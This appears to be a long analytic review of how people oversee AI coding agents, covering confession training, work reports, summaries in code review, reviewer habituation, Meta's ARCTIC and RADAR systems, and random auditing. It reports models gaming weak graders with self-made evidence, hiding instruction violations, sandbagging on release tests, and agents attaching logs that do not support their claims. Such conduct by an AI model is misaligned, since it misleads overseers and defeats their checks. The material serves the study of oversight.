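Making the larger model search for longer without a ledger also reduced underverified answers, to 52.9%. But it raised accuracy only to 41.3% and took an average of 70.5 steps, compared with 41.6 steps when the model used the ledger. Knowing which requirement still lacked evidence seems to have made the search more useful. Nobody has shown that this applies to code, where a requirement such as "works for existing customers" is harder to settle by looking something up.

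### Training a model to confess

Training might make an agent more likely to report what it failed to do. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model is told to write a separate "confession", in which it lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, judges whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

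During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. If the model being trained cheats on a task and then admits it, it keeps any reward it got by cheating and is also rewarded for the admission. An ordinary work report is part of the answer, so admitting a failure there could lower the reward.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model had trouble counting words exactly, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence without getting the lengths right. These labels were evidence produced by the model itself, and they misled the weak model that graded the answers. The model wrote in its confession that it had not met the word counts.

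*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that cheats on a task doesn't also cheat in its confession. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating earns more reward on average. A lie in the confession might also succeed half the time, but a model that cheated can point to the exact line where it did so, and the grader can easily confirm this. If an honest confession convinces the grader more than half the time, honesty earns more reward.

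In an experiment that supports this reasoning, the researchers deliberately used the same weak grader for answers and confessions. As training went on, the grader got worse at detecting answers that broke the instructions, but the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its violations.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of cases. This figure appears to be a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so it isn't comparable with the 13% of unfaithful claims that FaithDetector missed. If the model broke an instruction in half the cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 8.8% of its violations.

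Most of the missed violations occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. This seriously limits work reports. The agent that pushed to the wrong branch, for example, apparently thought it had finished, so it would have had nothing to confess. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

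The follow-up by Barak and colleagues used a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, it became more likely to say outright that it had failed an objective, rather than that it was unsure. Results appeared to get worse on one test, which measures whether a model deliberately does badly to avoid failing a condition for release. Most of these cases were borderline, since the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why. The researchers also note that a fixed format may not reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about, and the six fields above have the same weakness.

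### Costs and new sources of error

Evidence is meant to reduce how much a reviewer has to read, but it also adds to it. A full set of fields for each of six claims would turn a short paragraph into 36 entries, some with hundreds of lines of output behind them. A reviewer doesn't need all of that at once, so the report could show each claim with its version and anything unverified, and link to the output. Yang and colleagues advise concentrating on the claims that determine what people merge, deploy or build on.

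Software can also select the evidence, but it may leave out something that matters. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, studied agents that carry out tasks on websites. The agents averaged 12.26 steps per task, but a person needed only 3.09 of them to check the answer. Their system for picking out the relevant web pages found 86.3% of the pages that human annotators considered necessary, so it missed about one in seven.

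An agent can also attach a real log to a claim it doesn't support, as with the healthy service that was still running an older version. A reviewer who sees a log beside a claim may assume that the log supports it. Software can easily catch some of these mismatches by comparing the commit in the log with the one in the claim, but deciding whether a test covered the right conditions takes judgement.

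A model that makes that judgement may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote the report, just as a summarising model may have the same blind spots as the agent whose work it summarises. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may contain some of the same errors that FaithDetector makes, which would inflate its scores.

In the run with the largest improvement in Ko and colleagues' study, the same open-weight model searched, kept the ledger and later judged which answers were underverified, so some of the improvement may just be the model agreeing with itself. Accuracy, which a different model judged, also rose, so the ledger probably did help. Where possible, rerunning a command is a better check than a second model's opinion. Biome's unfiltered output, for example, doesn't depend on how any model reads the transcript.

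Agents could also avoid false claims by moving almost everything into the "not verified" field, but the report would then be nearly useless. Yang and colleagues suggest that evaluators compare an overstated, an accurate and an overcautious report of the same work, and penalise the overcautious one for leaving out progress that the records support.

### Whether people make better decisions

No study described here shows that reviewers make better decisions when reports link claims to evidence. Yang and colleagues say that nobody has tested how their proposed format affects readers, and Kim and colleagues offer only their two case studies. The closest evidence comes from small experiments with agents that use websites.

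Zhang and colleagues gave 14 people interactive versions of the selected pages, with the agent's searches and filters still in place. Participants finished faster and reported less effort, but this result covers only the tasks they completed correctly, so it doesn't show whether they caught more of the agent's errors.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* measured how accurately 12 people judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They found the most errors with a summary that set out the task's requirements, fewer with one built around citations, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. The researchers then designed an interface that stated the requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with another 12 people.

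They reported the results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary. Participants took less time to find errors with the new interface (−0.65), but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were considerably more confident with the new interface that the agent was right (0.85). These figures are imprecise because there were so few participants, but they raise the possibility that a well-organised report makes a wrong answer more convincing.

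## What reviewers do with short accounts

The experiments with web agents had few participants, and none of them reviewed code. Research on code review covers far more people, but most of it records what reviewers say, how often they approve changes or how many comments they leave. These measures don't show how many faults the reviewers missed.

### Faster reviews, longer queues

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers, most of whom had heavy reviewing loads. They then surveyed a random sample of code reviewers at the same company in July and August 2026. They analysed 2,590 responses, from about 9% of the people they contacted. Most questions went to only part of the sample.

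Most respondents (82%) had used AI for reviewing. Of the 996 who answered how they used it, 79% said it helped them understand pull requests. Interviewees asked AI for summaries or line-by-line walkthroughs, or about particular problems they suspected. In the survey, 68% said AI had made their reviews faster and 11% said slower, while 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% thought it had lowered it.

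But 62% also said they had trouble keeping up with the volume of code to review, and only 18% disagreed. Respondents who had reviewed code before AI-assisted authoring arrived described what had changed:

| Experience | More often now | Less often now |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author couldn't explain part of the change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
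| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The description lacked context the reviewer needed | 20% | 47% |

Descriptions seem to have improved while authors have become less able to explain their changes. So a thorough description is now weaker evidence that someone understands the code.

### What the survey can show

The 68% is a share of people, so it doesn't show how much time they saved. They were also judging from memory, and "using AI for review" includes generating comments as well as reading summaries. The answers about quality are even weaker evidence, because reviewers can't count the faults they never noticed. Of those surveyed, 54% found that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that they hadn't looked closely enough after relying on AI.

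Newman and colleagues also found that people who used AI for review, or saw more AI-written comments, did not have less trouble keeping up. Those who had used AI reported slightly more trouble.

AI could still be saving time. Suppose it cuts the average review from 20 minutes to 15. A developer who uses it for 30 reviews a week spends 7.5 hours reviewing instead of ten. A colleague who does 15 reviews a week without it spends five hours. A survey would find that the AI user spends more time reviewing, even though AI saved that developer 2.5 hours. One interviewee said that he built his reviewing agent because he could have spent eight hours a day on reviews.

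The researchers also asked whether keeping up had become harder, which partly deals with this problem, and again found no benefit from using AI. But people whose queues grew fastest may have been the most likely to adopt it. The survey suggests that AI hasn't solved the volume problem for its users, but can't show how much worse off they would be without it.

### The strategies reviewers preferred

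Respondents also chose up to two strategies, other than AI review, that had helped most. The most popular, at 27%, was expecting authors to review their own changes before submitting them, while 26% chose giving reviewers more context about the author's intentions and decisions, and 19% chose documenting unwritten knowledge about the code.

Only 11% chose blocking pull requests above a certain size or complexity, but just 18% had used this strategy or seen anyone use it. Its low rank may therefore reflect how rare it is more than how well it works.

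In a separate question about AI review, the top strategy was having authors run an AI review before asking a person to look. To manage their own attention, reviewers favoured three strategies about equally: concentrating on selected parts of a pull request, setting aside more time, and reviewing a narrower area of the code. Newman and colleagues caution that a strategy people find helpful may not improve review outcomes. They also report no helpful strategy for overreliance on AI.

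### An experiment with planted faults

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) measured what reviewers found and how long they took. The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 programs of 75 to 528 lines. The problems ranged from duplicated code and misleading comments to errors in logic.

In the study, 29 developers did 72 reviews, split equally among three conditions. Reviewers started with no help in the first, a review by GPT-4 in the second, and a list of every planted problem in the third. The researchers wrote this list, had ChatGPT reword it, and told participants it was machine-generated. Participants could keep, edit or delete the comments they received and add their own.

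| | No help | GPT-4's review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Median time | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Planted problems reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Confidence in the review, out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The differences in time could be due to chance, but there was no sign that either kind of help saved time. Even people with a complete and correct list had to read each comment and check it against the code.

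Participants given GPT-4's review ended up with longer reviews but didn't find more of the planted problems. On average, they kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised, but many were minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and GPT-4's additional findings averaged 1.6, compared with 2.2 for the planted problems.

GPT-4's reviews contained an average of 42% of the planted problems. If participants had also found half of the remaining 58%, the same share they found without help, they would have reported about 71%. Tufano and colleagues conclude that seeing the review first discouraged people from searching further. But GPT-4 may have listed mostly problems people would have found anyway, in which case an equally careful search would have added little.

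The experiment is too small to decide between these explanations. Its 95% interval runs from roughly half the odds of finding a given problem to twice the odds. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a current one would probably find more. People given the complete list reported twice as many planted problems but saved no time, and that result is a better guide to how a much stronger reviewer would help them.

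Both kinds of help listed faults. A change summary instead describes what the code does, so the reader still has to work out what might be wrong with it.

### Attention drawn to what the account mentions

The clearest evidence that a short account redirects attention is where participants left their comments. Without help, they commented on 484 different lines in total. With GPT-4's review, they commented on 371, although the average review covered about as many lines as before. Reviewers were therefore more likely to comment on the same code as one another.

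In one program, three people working without help raised eight issues on lines that only one of them mentioned. Three people who started with GPT-4's review raised three such issues. A team that assigns two reviewers to a change may gain less from the second reviewer if both start with the same account of it.

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the machine-written review only after the human reviewer has finished their own. That could keep the reviewer's search independent, but it wouldn't save time.

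Guiding reviewers' attention can also help. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment in which 85 people reviewed code, some after seeing existing comments. The comments helped people find certain types of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked. In another experiment, with 106 people, reviewers were more likely to find a bug if its file came earlier in the review, so every diff guides attention to some extent through the order of its files.

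It is less certain that a summary does this as strongly as a list of comments, because a comment points to a line, while "Customers can now download invoices as JSON" describes a feature. In the invoice example, a reviewer who started from that sentence would probably go to the code that handles the new format. The ownership check is missing from code only a few lines away, so they might notice the problem, but they would be less likely to if it were in another file.

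### Confidence in fluent text

A short account could also make reviewers more confident than they should be. Tufano and colleagues found only a small rise in confidence, which could be due to chance. They suggest that confidence depends mainly on understanding the program, which a list of problems doesn't help with. A summary does explain the program, so it could raise confidence more, even when it is wrong.

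Three studies covered earlier give some support to this. In one, poor explanations made programmers more confident in their judgements of AI-written checks. In another, a better-organised interface made people surer of a web agent's answers when they had missed an error. In the third, Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback made models more convincing without a matching gain in accuracy.

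None of these studies isolates the effect of fluent writing. An explanation adds information as well as fluent prose, the new interface changed both the content and the layout, and the models in Wen and colleagues' work learned to give different answers. To isolate fluency, researchers would have to keep the claims the same and change only the wording.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* surveyed 239 practitioners about how they decide whether an AI-written pull request deserves their time. They looked for a clear reason for the change, a limited scope, evidence of testing and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for the code. The paper points out that AI makes some of the usual signs of effort easier to produce, so reviewers may give more weight to signs that a person took part.

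One person interviewed by Newman and colleagues used to review code less rigorously when its author had a good record, but said every pull request now needs "the exact same scrutiny as if an intern has written the code". A polished description wouldn't reduce how much such a reviewer has to read.

### How people review agents' pull requests

GitHub records show what reviewers do outside experiments, but only the activity that gets recorded. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and 16% had some human participation.

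These figures seem to suggest that people hardly look at agents' work. But the researchers counted a pull request as unreviewed if nobody commented on it, so they couldn't see a maintainer who read the code and approved it silently. The comparison with human-written pull requests in the same projects is also less alarming:

| Projects with pull requests from both | Agents' | People's |
|---|---|---|
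| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Showed some human participation | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Human comments that gave instructions to an AI agent | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| Other human review comments, per pull request with human participation (calculated) | 1.4 | 2.4 |

People were about equally likely to take part in both kinds of review, but they wrote fewer comments on the agents' changes and addressed many of them to an agent. The last row leaves out automated-testing commands but includes short remarks such as "LGTM" ("looks good to me"), so it isn't a count of detailed criticisms. Duma and colleagues didn't adjust for the size of the changes. If the agents' changes were smaller, reviewers may have had less to say about them.

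Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied review comments on specific lines of code. When people reviewed human-written code, they used 31% of their opening comments to ask for clarification or otherwise try to understand the change, compared with 17% for agents' code. Reviewers were also more likely to tell an agent what to change without asking a question or describing a weakness (32.6%, compared with 11.7% for human authors).

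A reviewer might ask an agent fewer questions because its description already contains the answers. Alternatively, the reviewer might doubt that the agent can give a reliable reason, or might care only about getting the code changed. The comments can't show which explanation is right, but only the first would mean that the description was sufficient.

The 11.8% increase in review rounds mentioned earlier also comes from this study, but it amounts to only about a fifth of a round, because conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 rounds. The count includes agents' replies, so the increase doesn't necessarily reflect more work by reviewers. In one 16-turn exchange, the reviewer had to keep writing because an agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request and then said that it couldn't create one.

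### Habituation

Reviewers might also pay less attention after seeing many similar changes with similar descriptions. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared earlier and later reviews by each of 400 people who had reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents over seven months in 2025.

The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between the first and last tenths of the reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. 52% of reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less so.

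Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust does. Their main reason is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. But a reviewer who approves a change usually has fewer objections, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if everyone kept reading every line.

They have two better arguments. Approval of human-written pull requests fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. Approval of agents' work was also more closely related to the reviewer's experience than to the date, which is evidence against a general improvement in the agents. But experience grows with time, and half of the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, so the two effects are hard to separate. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks an agent does well and stopped giving it the others.

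The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality, so they can't rule out that the agents' code deserved more approvals. The median time before a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours, but they attribute this mainly to waiting.

Reviewers may plausibly become habituated to similar descriptions, but the study didn't examine descriptions, so it provides no direct evidence of this. If uniform descriptions caused habituation, one might expect to see it with Codex, which used headings and lists more than other agents. Approval of Codex's pull requests rose by only 1.8 percentage points, compared with 9.1 for GitHub Copilot's. But only 51 reviewers contributed to the Codex figure, and the true change could be anything from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 9.6.

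### When a summary may be better than the diff

All three mechanisms assume that a reviewer without a summary would read the code properly, but reviewers may skim a very long diff or give up halfway. In Newman and colleagues' interviews, people used AI to understand a pull request more often when it was large or complex, or when they didn't know that part of the code. These people may have read only part of the code with or without AI, in which case AI gave them some guidance as they read.

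Suppose a 1,000-line diff contains one fault, and a reviewer has time to read 200 lines carefully and will recognise the fault if they reach it. If they choose lines at random, they have a 20% chance of finding it. If a summary directs them to 200 lines that contain the fault half the time, their chance rises to 50%. The summary is useful as long as the lines it directs them to contain the fault more than 20% of the time.

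With a 150-line diff, the same reviewer could read every line and be sure to find the fault. A summary could then only lower their chances, because they might skip some lines after reading it.

The weakness in this argument is that the location of faults is related to what the summary mentions. An agent that accidentally removes an ownership check won't direct reviewers to that line. It is more likely to direct them to a complicated algorithm that it had difficulty with. A summary may therefore help reviewers find more faults overall while making them less likely to find the ones the agent overlooked.

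Some experimental evidence supports guided reading. Tufano and colleagues describe a study in which 11 people reviewed code with and without a tool that analyses which other parts of a program a change affects. With the tool, they worked quickly and found more bugs. The study was very small, and the tool examined the code itself instead of repeating the author's account of it. The result suggests that a summary of a long diff would be more useful if it listed the affected parts of the program, including any that the author didn't mention.

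Even a good guide can leave reviewers less familiar with the code than they want to be. One engineering manager told Newman and colleagues that changes were becoming "more black box, because I am asking AI to translate it". He was still looking for a way to follow both the overall picture and the details.

### The missing comparisons

None of these studies ran the experiment proposed earlier, in which a random half of the reviewers get a summary. A more informative version would plant one fault in the code and randomly assign reviewers to four groups. One group would get no summary, and the other three would each get a different one, which describes the faulty code accurately, describes it wrongly or leaves it out. If reviewers whose summary left out the faulty code found the fault less often than reviewers with no summary, the summary would have drawn their attention away from it.

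Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with short and long diffs under the same time limit. Reviewers might do best without a summary on a short diff, but benefit from even an incomplete one on a long diff. An experiment without a time limit would not show this difference, because participants could read the whole diff.

Habituation needs a longer study. A team could add known faults to a few practice changes every month and see whether reviewers catch fewer as they gain experience. The team could also give half the reviewers descriptions in one fixed format and the rest varied ones, to test whether uniformity makes a difference. All of these studies should record which lines people open as well as where they comment, since a reviewer who reads a line and finds nothing wrong leaves no comment.

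## Deciding what still has to be read in full

Reviewers who can't read every change can check whether each diff does what the developer asked for, and read closely where it doesn't. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes ARCTIC, a system Meta built to do this for changes written by coding agents.

### How ARCTIC compares a diff with the request

ARCTIC has four steps:

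1. A model lists the developer's goals. It reads the developer's conversation with the agent, any plans and linked tasks, and the title and description of the change, but not the diff.
2. A model lists what the diff does. It doesn't see the conversation or the description.
3. A model compares the two lists and gives the diff a "drift" score from 0 to 100. The score is higher if the diff misses a goal, or if it makes unrequested changes that are risky or clearly outside the task.
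4. A tool called Spotlight picks out the regions of the diff that most need a person to read them. One pass proposes regions, another rejects the weak ones, and the reviewer sees the few most serious.

The goals in step 1 are reasons for the change. If a diff adds a five-second time limit to requests to an outside service, the goal might be to stop the program from hanging when the service doesn't respond.

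A model that saw the diff in step 1 might assume that the developer wanted whatever the agent did, and so miss the drift. Withholding the diff doesn't fully prevent this, because step 1 uses the title and description, which the agent may have written. If the agent's description mentions "simplifying the account lookup", the model could list that as one of the developer's goals.

In the invoice example, step 1 should produce something like "let customers download invoices as JSON". Step 2 might produce "adds a JSON format" and "no longer limits the account lookup to the person asking". Nothing in the request matches the second item, so the drift score should rise. As with summaries, a vague item such as "updates the account lookup" could still hide the removal of the ownership check.

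### How accurate the signals are

To test the drift scores, the researchers had people score 118 diffs using the same five bands as the model. Agreement, measured by a quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.907, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. This measure treats a disagreement of one band as minor and penalises larger ones heavily. The model chose exactly the same band as the people for 64.4% of the diffs, and it did much worse in the middle of the scale:

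| Band (drift score) | Diffs | Share of these that the model placed correctly | Share of the model's placements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect alignment (0–10) | 24 | 83.3% | 95.2% |
| Minor drift (11–25) | 18 | 77.8% | 58.3% |
| Moderate drift (26–50) | 20 | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| Significant drift (51–75) | 25 | 36.0% | 47.4% |
| Major drift (76–100) | 31 | 83.9% | 78.8% |

Reviewers most need help with changes in the middle bands. A developer will probably notice major drift without a score, because the change meets none of the goals. A diff with moderate drift does most of what the developer wanted, but leaves something half done or adds something unwanted.

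The published rates imply that the model placed 24 diffs in the "minor" band and that ten of them belonged in other bands. At most four of those ten could have been perfectly aligned, so at least six of the 24 had moderate drift or worse. The researchers deliberately included many diffs with serious drift, so the model would probably underrate drift less often in everyday work.

Spotlight did worse. Maddila and colleagues tested it on 298 diffs, 208 of which had at least one problem that a human reviewer had raised and that was visible in the diff. On those 208, it found 9.7% of the known problems. In 9.8% of the diffs, one of its top five findings marked the location of a real defect, compared with 3.0% for Meta's existing AI reviewer.

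Spotlight could be more useful than these figures suggest, because some of its other findings may have been real problems that no reviewer had mentioned. But a reviewer who read only the highlighted regions would reach a known defect in about one in ten of the diffs that had one.

Spotlight was better at judging whether a diff needed any comment. It flagged 58.2% of the diffs with known problems. Its accuracy on all 298 diffs was 59.4%, and if that is a simple average, it also flagged about 38% of the clean diffs. The existing reviewer flagged 23.9% of the problematic diffs and, by the same calculation, about 5% of the clean ones. The clean diffs may have been unusually hard to judge, since each was the corrected version of a diff that had drawn complaints.

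### What happened when authors used it

Meta introduced ARCTIC gradually in spring 2026, and engineering teams could opt in to early access. If a change has low drift and Spotlight finds nothing, its author can attest that it is correct and merge it without a colleague reviewing it first. Authors attested to 37% of the eligible changes, and 76% of those were merged this way.

Meta attributed no defects to the self-reviewed changes, but developers reverted (undid) 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of standard changes. Maddila and colleagues consider this acceptable for an early version. Both results are hard to interpret because they don't give the number of self-reviewed changes. If there were about 300, a rate of 0.33% would mean one revert. The difference could then easily be chance, and the true defect rate could still be as high as 1%. If there were 10,000, the same rate would mean 33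 reverts, and the difference would be very unlikely to be chance.

The authors volunteered, and the changes had already passed ARCTIC's checks, so one would expect fewer reverts than usual. A higher rate is therefore more worrying than it would be for a random sample. However, some reverts are only precautions, and a revert may mean that somebody caught a problem before it did harm.

Showing authors the drift score may have helped them improve their changes. Drift fell by 5.76 points more from one version to the next among authors who saw the score than among those who didn't. The difference was only just statistically significant in a one-sided test, and the authors who saw the score had chosen to use the new interface.

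*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes another Meta system, RADAR, with much better reported results. RADAR merges some changes without any human review. Among the more than 535,000 changes it has reviewed, the revert rate is a third of the rate for other changes, and the rate of production incidents is a fiftieth. But RADAR approves only changes it classifies as low-risk, so the ones it merges should cause fewer problems even if its checks add nothing. Meta could measure the effect of skipping human review by randomly sending some of the eligible changes to a human reviewer and comparing their outcomes with those of the rest.

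### Time saved and defects missed

A team can estimate what it gains and loses by combining short accounts with some full reading. The calculation needs seven numbers:

- **S** is the time to read the short account of a change, in minutes.
- **F** is the time to read a change in full, in minutes.
- **f** is the share of changes flagged for full reading.
- **q** is the share of the other changes that the team picks at random and reads in full.
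- **d** is the share of changes that have a defect.
- **s** is the share of defective changes that are flagged.
- **h** is the share of defects that a full reading catches.

The reviewer reads every short account, every flagged change and a share q of the rest:

time per change = S + F(f + (1 − f)q)

A defect can be caught only if someone reads the change in full, either because of a flag or by chance:

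share of changes whose defect escapes = d(1 − h(s + (1 − s)q))

As an invented example, suppose a short account takes 5 minutes to read and a full reading takes 40. The team flags 15% of changes and reads 10% of the rest at random. One change in ten has a defect, the flags pick out half of the defective changes, and a full reading catches 70% of defects. For 1,000 changes, this gives:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
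|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |
| Read in full | 150 | 85 | 235 |
| Defective | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Defects caught | 35 | 3.5 | 38.5 |
| Defects that escape | 15 | 46.5 | 61.5 |

Review takes an average of 5 + 40 × 0.235 = 14.4 minutes per change, almost two-thirds less than the 40 minutes it takes to read everything. Defects escape in 6.15% of changes, about twice the 3% rate when the team reads everything.

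Whether that is a good trade depends on how long an escaped defect takes to deal with. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, proposes reporting the break-even point at which a time-saving tool stops being worthwhile. Here the team saves 25.6 minutes per change and lets through 3.15 more defects per hundred changes, so the break-even point is 25.6 / 0.0315, or about 813 minutes per escaped defect. The team saves time overall if an escaped defect takes less than 13.5 hours to deal with on average.

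If the flags picked out 80% of defective changes instead of 50%, and nothing else changed, escapes would fall to 4.3% with no extra review time. Raising only the random share from 10% to 30% would add 6.8 minutes per change and reduce escapes only to 5.5%, so random reading takes a lot of time for the few extra defects it catches.

The formula assumes that reading the short account doesn't affect how well people read the code. If reviewers concentrate on what the account mentions, h could fall. A drop from 70% to 50% would raise escapes to 7.3%. The formula also leaves out defects that reviewers spot from the short account alone, and counting those would lower the figure.

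### How good the flags need to be

Flagging 15% of changes at random would catch about 15% of the defective ones. A useful method has to do much better. Several teams have tried to predict which changes will cause trouble.

In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), Abreu, Murali and colleagues tested models that Meta used to hold back risky changes during busy periods. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), Kurup, Vyas and colleagues did something similar for Amazon's Prime Video, where about 5% of changes caused an incident. The shares of changes flagged at Prime Video are calculated from the published precision and recall. *DRS-OSS* (2025) describes an open-source tool that scores the risk of each change.

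| Method | Changes flagged (f) | Risky changes flagged (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's regression model (Abreu and colleagues) | 5% | 18.7% |
| The same model, flagging more | 10% | 27.9% |
| The same model, flagging half | 50% | 84.6% |
| *DRS-OSS*, on open-source projects | 30% | 86.4% |
| Prime Video, trained classifier (Kurup and colleagues) | 4.3% | 78.8% |
| Prime Video, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with examples | 24.8% | 77.9% |

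The two Prime Video methods caught almost the same share of risky changes, but Sonnet flagged nearly six times as many changes. With the reading times and random share from the invented example, a review would average 10.5 minutes with the classifier and 17.9 with Sonnet. A team choosing a flagging method needs to know both f and s, because a method can catch almost everything by flagging almost everything.

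Kurup and colleagues found that the amount of code changed was a weak guide, which counts against the rule of reading the longest diffs in full, even though that rule needs no model. A classifier using only measures of size had an F1 score of 0.565, compared with 0.809 for one using only features of the code itself, such as its complexity and nesting. Leaving the size measures out of the full classifier made almost no difference.

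All of these methods predict bugs or production incidents. A change that does the wrong thing without breaking anything wouldn't count as risky, and neither would one that is hard to maintain. It is therefore unknown how well the methods identify everything a reviewer cares about.

Spotlight's figures would give a disappointing result in the invented example. With 58% of defective changes and 38% of clean ones flagged, the team would read almost half of all changes in full, at an average of 23 minutes per change. Even then, 5.6% of changes would have an escaped defect, compared with 6.8% if the team read the same number at random. ARCTIC also uses drift, which might catch some changes that Spotlight misses, but Maddila and colleagues didn't measure the two together in this way.

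Meta is more cautious than the invented team. By default, RADAR lets only the 5% of human-written changes with the lowest predicted risk skip ordinary review, and those changes must also pass its other checks. For trusted kinds of automated change, the limit is 50%.

### When the work gets longer

If the short account stays at one page while the agent's work grows, S stays the same but F doesn't. In the example, the team reads 23.5% of changes in full, so every extra minute of full reading adds 0.235 minutes to the average:

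| Time to read a change in full | Average time at 23.5% read in full | Share the team could read while keeping the average at 14.4 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 14.4 minutes | 23.5% |
| 80 minutes | 23.8 minutes | 11.8% |
| 400 minutes | 99 minutes | 2.4% |

The total still grows linearly with F, but more slowly than it would if the team read everything. Adams and colleagues report that the average change merged by a person at Meta more than doubled in length in a year. If reading time also doubled, the example team would move from the first row to the second.

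The average can stay constant only if the share read in full falls as the work gets longer. Defects will then escape, however good the flags are. In the last row, the team reads 2.4% of changes, but 10% have a defect. Even if every change it reads is defective, it sees less than a quarter of the defects and catches 70% of those, so at least 8.4% of changes have a defect that escapes. Longer changes also have more room for defects, so d would probably rise.

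Checking a fixed number of claims in the report has the same weakness. Suppose a report contains one false claim and the reviewer checks five claims at random. The chance of picking the false one is 83% if the report has six claims, but 8% if it has 60. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) found that partial checks reveal least when a text is mostly correct with a few hidden errors, and that these errors become easier to miss as the text grows. It recommends checking more claims in longer texts or limiting their length.

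A team can sometimes safely read less of a long change if a short program produced it. If a script renames a function in 5,000 places, a reviewer can read the script and the tests instead of 5,000 edits. In RADAR, once someone has approved a script that always makes the same kind of edit, its diffs no longer need individual AI review. When a language model writes the edits, RADAR checks each diff individually because each may be different.

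### Reading some changes at random

Reading randomly chosen changes catches few defects for the time it takes, but it is the only part of the procedure that shows what the flags miss. Reviewers who read only flagged changes could find 35 defects in every 1,000 changes and never learn that another 50 defective changes had gone through unread.

In the invented example, reviewers find an average of 3.5 defects in the 85 unflagged changes they read at random. Those are a tenth of the 850 unflagged changes, so reviewers would have found about 35 defects if they had read them all. They also find 35 in the flagged changes, which suggests that the flags pick out about half of the defective changes. The team doesn't need to know h for this estimate, as long as reviewers catch the same share of defects in both groups.

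The team can use the same readings to estimate how often the short accounts are misleading. After reading the diff and the relevant parts of the transcript, the reviewer compares them with the summary or work report and records any false claim or serious omission. If six of the 85 accounts are misleading, the estimated rate for unflagged changes is 7%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 15%. To get a rate for all changes, the team has to average this with the rate for flagged changes, weighting each group by its share of all changes.

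A few precautions make these estimates more reliable. Software should pick the changes after the agent has finished, so that neither the agent nor the developer knows in advance which ones someone will read. Reviewers should read the diff before the short account, because the account could draw their attention away from errors. They shouldn't swap a long or tedious change for an easier one, since the sample would no longer represent the unread changes.

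A small sample gives only a rough estimate. With an average of 3.5 defects per 1,000 changes, the team could easily find one or seven. It would estimate that the flags pick out 78% of defective changes if it found one, but only 33% if it found seven. The team needs to combine results over several months, and start again if it switches agents.

Lawyers have the same problem when they search large collections of documents and leave most of them unread. They call the share of relevant documents in the unread pile "elusion". According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), reviewers must sample 2,399 documents to estimate elusion within two percentage points with 95% confidence. A software team that read 85 randomly chosen changes a month would need more than two years to read that many.

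A team can also use the results to adjust how much it flags. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for any system that gives each decision a confidence score. A person checks every decision that scores below a threshold, plus a random share of the others. If the person finds an error in one of the randomly chosen decisions, the threshold rises, so more decisions are checked. If the person finds an error in a decision that scored below the threshold, the threshold falls slightly.

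Suppose the team is willing to leave 20% of all errors unchecked and randomly checks one in ten of the decisions that score above the threshold. An error found in these random checks then raises the threshold 35 times as much as an error found below the threshold lowers it. Each error found in the random checks represents about ten errors, nine of them unchecked. If people also find 35 errors below the threshold, there are about 45 errors in total, and the nine unchecked ones make up 20% of them.

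The procedure approaches its target even if the confidence scores are poor, although poor scores mean more checking. But it assumes that the person always spots an error, and it needs many errors to work well. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the distance from the target is at most

(1/step size + 1/random share) / expected number of errors

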